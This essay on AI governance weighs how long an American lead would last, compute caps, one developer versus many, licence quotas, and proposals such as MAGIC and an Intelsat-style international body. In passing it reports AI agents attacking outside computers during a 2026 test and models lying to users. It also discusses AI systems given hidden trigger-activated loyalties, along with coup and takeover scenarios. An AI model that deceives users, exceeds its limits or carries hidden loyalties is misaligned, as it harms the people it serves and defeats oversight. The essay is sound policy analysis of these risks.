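Critics object that the American lead is too short to be useful. The arithmetic supports them if followers keep up their pace whatever the leaders do. Epoch AI measured a lag of seven months. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, the Chinese would draw level after 14 months. The Americans would have taken those 14 months to make seven months' progress, gaining seven months for safety work. If they slowed by only a quarter, the lead would last 28 months, but they would still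 gain seven. On these assumptions, the leader can gain exactly as much time as it is ahead, however it spreads the delay.

Amodei's year or two would thus require a lead of the same length. Anthropic seems to want a similar lead. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the company's paper, gives Anthropic's target as 12 to 24 months by 2028.

ChinaTalk argues that the usual calculation is too pessimistic because followers would slow down too. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more but probably not eliminate it, since each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies fell to 80% of theirs, the seven-month lead would last about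 23 months. The Americans would gain nearly 12 months, rather than the seven they would have if Chinese companies kept to full speed.

The strength of this reply depends on how much followers rely on leaders, and there is little evidence for that. The reply is also in tension with Amodei's call to stop distillation. If American companies shut off every way of learning from their models, Chinese labs would fall further behind, but they would no longer slow down when the Americans did. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the lead would then be 13 to 14 months, which would be the most time the leaders could gain.

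Nobody has shown that companies can close these channels completely. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But according to ChinaTalk, Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and the answers. Programming is especially hard to protect because much of the work happens on the customer's computer. A rival can record the model's actions there, test whether the code works and train on the result without seeing the reasoning.

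A compute cap that applied to everyone would make the lead matter less. Leaders could spend years on safety research at the cap because nobody else would be allowed to pass it. Their lead would serve mainly as insurance against a rival leaving the agreement or cheating, and it would shrink as late entrants reached the cap, though denial would slow this. The case for denial is therefore weaker under a cap that governments can enforce and stronger under one they expect to fail.

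### How large a lead would be enough

Qian objected in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that supporters of a lead never say when it is large enough. During a visit to Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies she saw that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

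She argues that the missing number reflects anxiety more than measurement. Tests keep showing Chinese models months behind, yet people point to other Chinese strengths as signs that China is about to win. She examines several of these and finds most of them irrelevant to a slowdown:

- **Talent:** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
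- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips.
- **Data:** Labs in both countries train largely on the same internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the content. Progress increasingly comes from later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese labs still buy.

Qian expects that unless people address this anxiety, "get ahead first" will remain a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, already using a short lead to argue this way. He said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If a six-month lead is too short to risk and a two-year lead is worth extending, no lead would be long enough for a government to slow down. Transformer's *How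 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that technology companies have used the supposed race with China to argue for lighter regulation, which gives them a reason to avoid defining what winning the race would mean.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would respond to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

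Amodei has a partial defence, since he does not ask governments to wait for a larger lead before they act. He wants companies to slow down now, and Anthropic has already begun to admit evaluators. A government could answer Qian by setting thresholds in advance for when it would change pace. It might commit to slow down by half whenever the gap on a public index exceeded nine months, and to speed up again if the gap fell below four. Others could then see whether it meant to use the lead to be more cautious. But China would also learn how close it could come before the Americans sped up, and both sides would have reason to dispute the index.

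It is also difficult to slow down while widening a lead. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, applies a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The column reports that in the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before, but not when its chip supply is cut. The model is greatly simplified, but it raises the possibility that a shared understanding of the danger would do more than export controls to make a pause safe.

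### Whether exclusion would last

States that cannot buy advanced chips have a reason to smuggle them, make their own or find methods that need fewer. Belfield acknowledged all three dangers in 2024, but replied that export controls already created the same incentives, that smuggling was fairly small, and that China was years if not decades from making its own advanced chips. His view of smuggling now looks too optimistic, given the IFP estimate that smuggled chips supply about a fifth of Chinese AI compute.

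Export controls may have delayed China, even if they also pushed it to build its own chip industry. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a technology official in the Biden White House, argues that China already had the talent and the energy, and that the race would have been much tighter if it had also had the chips. But the delay is temporary, while the domestic industry could be permanent. Once a state makes its own chips, exporters can no longer offer it access in return for good behaviour.

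A fixed ceiling weakens denial further. Belfield's argument relies on chips going out of date quickly, so that a state cut off from new ones soon falls behind. This holds only while the frontier keeps moving. If every developer stops at 10^25 FLOP, chips that can reach the ceiling this year will still be able to reach it five years from now, as long as they still work. China already has far more chips than it needs for this. At this ceiling, chip controls could keep out small states and private groups that had not yet bought enough chips, but not China, the rival that Amodei worries about most. The controls would have more effect at 10^27, where a run needs a hundred times as many chips.

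Efficient methods would undermine exclusion even more, since developers short of chips have the most reason to look for them. ChinaTalk doubts that these developers find more such methods than richer labs, which can run more experiments, and notes that useful methods spread in both directions. Under a cap, however, even a few discoveries by excluded developers could matter a great deal, because they would let anyone build more capable AI within the compute limit.

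### Whether the leaders deserve their position

The plan also assumes that the leaders will use their lead well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the competing companies should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public and has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, so it would benefit from a slowdown that protected its position.

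Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can draw others towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being the leader. The blogger Zvi responds to both admissions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if the best current practices are still far from adequate, a company gains little by improving them while encouraging everyone to build superintelligence sooner.

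Outside evaluators and binding laws are a better answer to Karpf than the companies' good intentions. Amodei supports both, and his November essay calls for legislation on risk assessment, audits and the pace of development. Such rules could make a small group of companies more trustworthy, and inspectors could check five companies more thoroughly than 50.

They would do less to restrain a government with a commanding lead over its rivals. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the writer Sebastian Mallaby points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. He suggests that a somewhat stronger China might even be stabilising. One case from the end of a world war is weak evidence about AI, but it counts against the assumption that a lead is safe because of who holds it.

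## The case for many independent developers

A multipolar frontier, in which many independent developers hold models near the highest permitted level, does not depend on the good conduct of whoever is ahead. No developer could easily dominate the others, and each would have the skill to notice when a rival's model misbehaved. A state outside the leading group could switch suppliers if one cut it off. Supporters accept that more developers means more places where something can go wrong, but they think a society can recover more easily from many separate mistakes than from one company or government gaining control that nobody can undo.

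Much of the detailed argument comes from a narrower debate about whether to merge Western developers into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines such a merger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They call development centralised if only one project does the main training, because the others have joined it or a government has closed them. A compute cap alone would not centralise development in this sense, since any number of projects could train under it.

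### How rivals might correct one another

Competition can improve safety as well as harm it. It gives developers a reason to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, Davidson went further, arguing that one good developer could improve the whole field. It might find and share a way to align advanced AI, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. He thought the experimental evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five labs, chosen at random, stayed open.

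A commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors and had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. The commenter gave these three achievements, if they happened, 75%, 30% and 20% chances of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. Later in the discussion, both became slightly more pessimistic about customer pressure, because people had kept using highly capable models that lied to them.

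A compute cap could make labs even less likely to share safety techniques. Labs at the cap would compete mainly on methods, so they would have a reason to keep a safety technique secret if it also improved their product. They would still have a competitive reason to expose one another's failures.

### What a merger would do to racing and security

A single Western project would have no Western competitor to race. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them.

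The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. It might also prompt China to merge its own developers, or to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project could be slower and less inventive than several companies. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop when a pause mattered most. These worries would matter much less under a cap that both countries obeyed.

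Security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from government, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. It might also have more staff than the companies it replaced combined, which would give spies more people to recruit. In an example from the discussion, three labs with 100 staff each become one project with 1,000.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post offered a calculation that favours the merger. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, and a 33% chance against each of three companies because the hacker must divide the effort. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67^3, or 70%. The three companies would match the single project's safety only if each kept the hacker's chance to about 21%.

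One of the two researchers replied that several projects only need to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. The researcher thought the American government could probably bring two to five projects up to level four of RAND's five-level security scale, and perhaps to level five. The estimate doesn't cover 30 projects, or projects in countries with weaker security services.

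### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and Hadshar favor several projects over one mainly because a single project would concentrate power. It would control more resources than any of its predecessors and would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government. With several projects, the president and senior officials would have less time for each, so each would stay more independent of the state.

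A coup would be easier if a single project led AI development. Its organisers normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of this work without needing to be persuaded. The leader of a lone project could keep the most advanced systems for private use, and nobody outside the project would have anything similar to resist with.

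The leader could also give the systems what Forethought calls secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards a small group. An AI adviser might subtly favour the group in its recommendations, or obey the group when a hidden trigger is used. Detecting these loyalties takes rare technical skill, and rival developers are the outsiders most likely to have it. But fierce competition can also hide the problem, because a chief executive can use it as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

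Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the same danger between states. The board of the first successful project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If the AI improved very rapidly, the project might automate nearly all of the economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed, becoming a world government in practice. The note calls these possibilities speculative. A private company is the least likely to become one, since its own government could take it over first. Other countries would find a government's project harder to stop, though they might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips to pressure that government into sharing the model's weights.

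The note therefore prefers a project under several governments, so that the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. This argument supports dividing control, which can be done within one project as well as between several. Davidson and Hadshar likewise suggest that a single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could accept limits on its lobbying and its right to make money. But they point out that a powerful project could abandon such rules, whereas a company with strong rivals has to compete.

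A higher cap also increases the danger of a coup. The models allowed under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could not realistically replace an army and a civil service, but the systems permitted late in Plan A, which outperform top human experts, could do much of the work of both.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but stress that they are very unsure. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. One way they suggest to govern several projects well is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model, which is close to a cap with licences.

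### If AI takeover is the greater danger

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that a higher figure could change their conclusion. One commenter thought the whole argument depended on this estimate. Concentrated power is a danger only if the people who build an AI can control it. If they can't, how careful the first successful project is matters more than how many others are close behind.

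Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that a merger might not help even if takeover were likely, because it could provoke a faster race with China. This is a good objection to a sudden national project, but a weaker one to an international agreement that limits the number of developers everywhere, since the limit would also apply to China.

Another commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn containing safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody races. The commenter thought that one bad draw would do more harm than a good one could prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting, and doubted that a safe system built three months earlier would help much. The response was that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and that a dangerous system would do less damage if other powerful, safe systems existed.

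They disagree mainly about whether defenders with similar AI could stop an attacker. Davidson's answer depends on how capable the models are. He expects that for the next few years one good developer will do more good than one bad developer does harm, but he thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

The case for many developers under a compute cap depends on how high the cap is. Under a low cap, a bad model is survivable, but a monopoly would not have much power either, so there is less to gain from breaking it up. Under a high cap, a monopoly is dangerous, and so is every additional developer who might make a mistake. The case is strongest between the two, where a monopoly could dominate other people but no single model could overwhelm the defences of the rest. Nobody has shown how much compute puts a cap in that range, or whether a fixed cap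 would stay there for long as algorithms improve.

### A joint project for middle powers

American companies are poor checks on one another if one government can direct them all. Independence between governments matters more, yet Davidson and Hadshar assume that AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third centre of AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, which has 29 contributors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

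The members would be "bridge powers", meaning countries that have substantial AI talent, data and computing facilities but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Most of the memo's example facilities are European, but its contributors also come from institutions in Canada and South Korea. Members would share the costs and the rights to use the results, and would have a few central facilities and a leadership free to act quickly.

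The partnership is meant to spare its members a choice between depending on foreign AI and being weaker without it. A country that relied on American or Chinese models could lose its data, face worse terms of trade or suddenly lose access. The risk is greatest in public services, because citizens cannot take their taxes or medical records to another provider. But avoiding foreign models could leave a country behind economically and militarily.

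Published models are only a partial solution. Their licences can restrict important uses, as when Meta bans most military applications of its Llama models. Governments may also forbid publication once models become dangerous enough, and a compute cap would do so if it banned open weights near the ceiling.

Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could reach the frontier by combining computing facilities, paying jointly for expensive expert-labelled data, and betting on new methods rather than matching American spending. They also hope to bring leading researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who now work for American companies and might not want to leave.

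Computing power is the obvious weakness. Using Epoch AI's records of chip clusters, the memo estimates that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

A cap would make the task much easier. At the speeds in the earlier worked example, 79,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under four days and one of 10^27 in about a year. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and if they matched the H100, it could finish the smaller run alone in 12 days. Bridge powers could therefore reach the frontier without one another's chips under a low cap such as 10^25 FLOP, but would need to pool them under a cap of 10^27. The memo expected Europe to have five large facilities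 by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips, which together could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

According to the memo's notes, the partnership would still depend on chips sold by American companies. It would depend on them less under a fixed compute cap, because older chips would stay useful.

The partnership would add only one developer, however many countries joined. It would protect its members without giving each a separate frontier model to guard. Withholding the model from others would also be harder for the partnership than for a single government, because members with different interests would have to agree to it.

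### The nuclear precedent

Political scientists had a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz gave the classic defence of their spread in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that these weapons make war so costly that states become cautious, especially weak states. He saw no reason to think that new nuclear states would care less about survival than the old ones did. He also relied on the slow pace of the spread, as he counted only seven nuclear states in 35 years.

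Waltz set three conditions for a force that deters attack. Part of it must appear able to survive a first strike and hit back, it must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and it must be impossible to launch by accident or without permission. He believed small states could meet these conditions. Warheads are easy to hide and move, and an attacker who missed even one could lose a city. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes his nuclear world as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets", since he expected even a nuclear exchange to stay small and end quickly.

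Scott Sagan of Stanford University answered Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which shares its title with the 1981 paper. Waltz summed up his position as "more may be better", and Sagan summed up his as "more will be worse". According to a summary on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, Sagan's school argues that the good sense of national leaders is not enough, because military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an American air base in California test-fired a missile, and staff at a silo in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch on their own. Sagan expected some new nuclear states to do worse, particularly where the armed forces are busy with domestic politics.

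Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz a "completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

Waltz's work is also awkward for supporters of a multipolar frontier to cite. He thought a world with two great powers was more peaceful than one with several, because each of the two knows who threatens it and can judge the other's strength. He did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to create more great powers, since a state needs more than a few warheads to become one. He also denied that middle powers could usefully combine their nuclear forces, arguing that technology mattered more than numbers and that no state would let its partners make a decision that might destroy it. Compute is easier to combine, since data centres in different countries can work on the same training run, but members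 of a joint AI project could still disagree about using its model in a conflict.

His idea of deterrence fits AI badly. A ceiling-level model does not by itself let a state punish an attacker, and the hardware that runs it is hard to protect. Large data centres stay in one place, and inspectors under a cap would know where most of them were. A state could hide copies of its weights, but they would be useless unless enough chips survived to run them. States with nuclear weapons could still use them to deter attacks on their data centres, but this would not help states that had only AI.

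Small differences in capability may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Waltz argued that better missiles on one side do not make the other side's missiles obsolete, because missiles do not have to fight each other. But AI systems used to attack computer networks do have to fight the systems that defend them. A compute cap would help keep rivals level, provided none of them had much better methods.

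Theft of an AI model is harder to notice than theft of a warhead, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Deterrence also works only on those who fear punishment. It might not work on a terrorist with a stolen model, and it gives no assurance about an AI system pursuing its own goals. The spread might not be slow either, since late entrants under a cap could arrive within months or a few years.

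Sagan's argument applies more directly, because AI companies are organisations too. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 supports his view that more developers will have more accidents, but it also shows that limiting frontier development to the leading companies would not prevent accidents.

### Two, five or thirty developers

Most of the arguments against a single developer no longer apply once there are a few. In the discussion of his post, Davidson said he still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing.

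The ideal number of developers might be small. To see why, suppose that over some period each developer has a 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control and a 10% chance of having its model stolen, and that all these events are independent. A dictator must control every developer to have no rival, but thieves need to steal only one model.

| Number of developers | Chance that would-be dictators control them all | Chance that thieves steal at least one model |
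|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 30 | Practically zero | 96% |

Adding a second developer removes nine-tenths of the first risk. Going from five developers to 30 removes almost nothing more and more than doubles the risk of theft. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any equal chances, as long as the developers are independent.

Developers in the same country often won't be independent, because one government could seize them all. If there were a 2% chance of that happening, the risk of a takeover in that country could not fall below 2%, however many developers it had. Five developers under three governments could therefore be a better safeguard than 30 under one. The same reasoning favours the bridge powers' partnership over another American start-up.

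Having thirty developers instead of five would have some advantages. Developers would find it harder to fix prices or act together against their customers, and more countries would have a developer of their own. But people can gain access to AI without training it. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. A state that trusted none of the five suppliers would still want its own model for the sake of independence. Other states would then bear part of the added risk of theft and accidents.

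A compute cap would not by itself keep the number of developers at five. Forethought points out that a second project can cover its costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. By the same logic, the cheaper a training run at the cap is, the more developers the market can support. At a cap of 10^25 FLOP, renting the chips for a run costs about $20 million, so the number of developers could easily pass 30 unless governments limited it.

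## Limiting the number of licensed developers as well as the size of runs

A cap on training runs limits how strong the best permitted models can be, and a licence quota limits how many developers may train them. A quota could not replace the cap, because without a cap even five licensed developers could keep enlarging their runs. Under higher caps, the cost of training now keeps the number of developers small, but this limit would weaken as chips improved.

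### How the two limits combine

If every licensed developer may carry out two full-size runs a year, the total training compute permitted each year is twice the per-run ceiling times the number of licences.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Licences | Total permitted training per year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5 | 10^26 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 10^27 |
| 10^26 | 5 | 10^27 |
| 10^26 | 50 | 10^28 |

Fifty developers who each train one model at 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as five who each train one at 10^26. The 50 models would be weaker, but thieves would have ten times as many targets. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would choose the lower ceiling, while someone who mainly fears theft might choose fewer developers. If licences don't limit the number of runs, however, five developers could train 50 models between them.

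Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats the number of projects as a danger in itself. If an agreement collapsed, the stock of chips would determine how fast AI could improve itself, and any project with enough chips and know-how could start that process. A cap on the size of each run doesn't directly limit the stock of chips or the number of such projects. A quota on licensed developers does limit the number of projects, provided that unlicensed developers cannot collect large numbers of chips for other purposes.

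A quota also needs a licensing threshold somewhat below the ceiling, since otherwise an unlicensed firm could train at 99% of the ceiling. The gap between the two determines how long exclusion lasts. If the threshold were a tenth of the ceiling, an unlicensed developer could match today's ceiling-level models after about two years at the pessimistic rate of progress used earlier. Licensed developers would have more capable models by then, but a quota only delays the spread of any given capability unless the threshold keeps falling.

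### A fixed number of licences

Most licensing plans set conditions for getting a licence rather than limiting the number of licensed developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and grant it to developers who meet safety requirements, including a detailed plan for reducing risks.

Under a quota, an authority might set the number of licences, choose among the qualified applicants, license each winner for a limited period, and refuse to renew the licence if the developer breaks the rules. Chips could help with enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes chips that stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator or treaty body issues a new licence. The regulator would have to guard against forged licences.

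Licensing would give the authority the power to target a particular developer, which a universal cap would not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips with built-in rules, points out that a rule written for everyone gives its makers little arbitrary power over any one developer. The power to target is useful against a developer that has cheated, but the authority could also use it against one that has only displeased a government.

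The US government has already begun informally approving the release of models, though not their training. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the Trump administration approved a broad release. The think tank doubts that OpenAI's agreement was wholly voluntary, given how the government had treated Anthropic.

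Licensed developers would decide who could use their models unless their licences required them to serve everyone. An excluded developer could still train models below the licensing threshold, adapt published models and buy access to the licensed ones. It could also try to train in secret. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* objects that malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. A quota therefore needs the same monitoring of chips and data centres as the cap.

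### One consortium above the cap

A quota on licensed developers could be as low as one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), the policy paper behind Miotti and Wasil's plan, combines MAGIC with a global compute cap, but their draft treaty does not exempt MAGIC from the cap.

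The proposal has two thresholds. Developers above the lower one would face audits, closer monitoring and strict reporting requirements from their own governments. Runs above the higher one would be illegal outside MAGIC. Member states would require cloud companies to block such runs, keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

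Researchers in the laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best available when the paper appeared (GPT-4) and try to build versions whose limits they could understand and prove. They would move to stronger models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The site would be disconnected from the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks, and face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore.

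The United States and China could found MAGIC with a group of supporting countries and promise early on that all others could join. Hausenloy and colleagues set out no voting rules. They would let many states join the ban but only a few researchers do the most sensitive work, so most members would see little of the models they were paying for. Members would share the results, starting with scientific discoveries such as medical advances, which cost almost nothing to pass on. General-purpose systems would come later, if the laboratory judged them safe.

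An excluded developer could keep building narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection, and could train general models with up to 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the ceilings compared earlier.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. This would in effect be a fixed quota of developers with a common owner, with somewhat weaker security and control than a single laboratory.

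### One project for pre-training

A proposal from the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay would separate training large models from selling them. One project would do all large pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It would also test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and do only as much post-training as this work required. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access.

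The plan aims to prevent dangerous competition while keeping the competition that helps customers. Only the central project could increase the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used in pre-training, so no Western rival could pressure it to hurry. The companies would compete on price and quality. The project would have no products and would be strictly banned from other activities, so it could not sell services, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

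The central project and whoever supervised it would decide when stronger models appeared, and the public would use them through the companies. A developer barred from pre-training could still enter the product market if the project had to supply every qualified company on equal terms. The proposal concerns Western development, so foreign developers could still compete unless an international cap also applied to them.

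Pre-training is no longer most of the work, however, because so much compute now goes into the reinforcement learning that follows. The companies could race one another on reinforcement learning if they were allowed to do as much of it as they liked, but they would have little left to do except packaging if the project did it all. A limit on post-training, such as the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, would be one way to maintain the division of work between the project and the companies.

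Giving model weights to six companies would also create six more places they could be stolen from. The companies could instead adapt the models on the project's own computers without holding a copy. This would improve security but give the project more control over the companies. Even if it were banned from selling products, the project would still have the best AI research agents for its own use. The proposal acknowledges that someone would have to work out whether such limits on the project's power could last.

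### A jointly owned body on the Intelsat model

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model because satellites, like AI, were commercially valuable and strategically important. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

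Votes were allocated according to use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and a guaranteed majority later. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For certain decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate, and in the permanent agreements of 1973 it accepted a limit of 40% on its share of the votes.

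Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, turns this into a draft treaty for AI. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half of its computing power would be on American territory, all founders could shut down its data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

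The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% together, and countries in good standing 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds. The United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to make these decisions without anyone else's votes.

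Companies would not vote, which could upset this balance. If votes were divided in proportion to voting members' shares and companies bought the whole 23%, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 68%, enough for a two-thirds majority alone. The note's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

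Outsiders would keep more freedom than under MAGIC. Anyone could train models with up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Members could get approval for larger runs if inspectors confirmed that the model could do little to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to the models the body opened to them. Only members could buy frontier chips. States that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

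MacAskill offers the plan tentatively and has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to solve alignment. One reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with so many participating countries could keep its technology from spreading at all. Splitting the weights among the founders partly addresses this concern, but it does not protect the methods, because researchers know them.

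### Who gets the licences

Once the number of licences is fixed, allocating them is likely to be the hardest part of an agreement. Licences are valuable because they keep competitors out, so five holders would lobby hard against a sixth. In Cournot's model, where a few firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to supply, going from five sellers to ten cuts the mark-up over running costs by 45% and each seller's profit by 70%. These figures are only a rough guide, because AI models are not identical and published models below the licensing line would hold prices down.

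The easiest rule is to give licences to the developers already at the frontier. It needs no contest, it keeps the leaders' cooperation, and inspectors already know their facilities. But it shuts out late entrants and lets incumbents keep the profits from scarcity. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licences inherently anti-competitive and a way to enrich incumbents, and sees more value in safety standards and a new agency to enforce them. In Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal said a licensing system could be made workable for firms with fewer resources, but did not explain how. Microsoft, an incumbent, was at the time promoting licences for a small number of very advanced models.

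Auctioning licences would let a newcomer in if investors thought it could make better use of a licence than an incumbent. The public would also receive the profits created by the scarcity of licences. An auction would not lower prices for users, since the number of sellers would stay the same, and poor countries would rarely win a licence. If holders could resell their licences, the richest developer might buy several to keep rivals out, so the rules would need to limit how many each owner could hold.

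Plan A includes a related market in permits for computing power and robots, rather than licences to train. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a cap-and-trade system whose proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario has the United States capping robots at 80 million in 2032, with permits costing about $200,000 each. At that price, all the permits would be worth $16 trillion, and the reviewer thinks the price would be higher. These figures are fictional, but with so much at stake, companies and voters would both press governments to change the cap. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that target the ownership of compute and robots, or the income from them, will reduce inequality. An auction whose proceeds go to citizens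 would share out some of that income, but it would leave a few companies in control of the models.

National quotas would guarantee licences to countries that could not win an auction, much as the American AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 assigned chip quotas. Each government could then choose its own developers, and companies would lobby their own governments. Countries would find it hard to agree on how to divide the licences. If 20 licences were allocated by present computing capacity, the United States would get 15, China three, the European Union one and everyone else one, based on Miailhe's figures. If they were allocated by population, the United States would get one, China three, the European Union one and the rest of the world 15.

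The review of Plan A predicts the same dispute over robots, with the two countries' positions reversed. China has more robots, so the United States would object to quotas based on existing numbers, while a limit per person would shrink China's lead. The reviewer sees no obvious terms on which the two countries could settle. They might trade concessions, with the United States keeping its share of compute and China its share of robots. But any quota based on existing holdings gives states a reason to build as much as they can before signing.

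Allocating licences by safety record would reward the behaviour the agreement is meant to encourage. But a newcomer has no record with runs at the compute ceiling, so the authority would have to judge it on smaller runs or admit it on probation. The rule could also disqualify a leading developer such as OpenAI, whose agents attacked outside computers during a test in 2026. Developers would lobby over what counts as an accident, and some might hide accidents from the authority.

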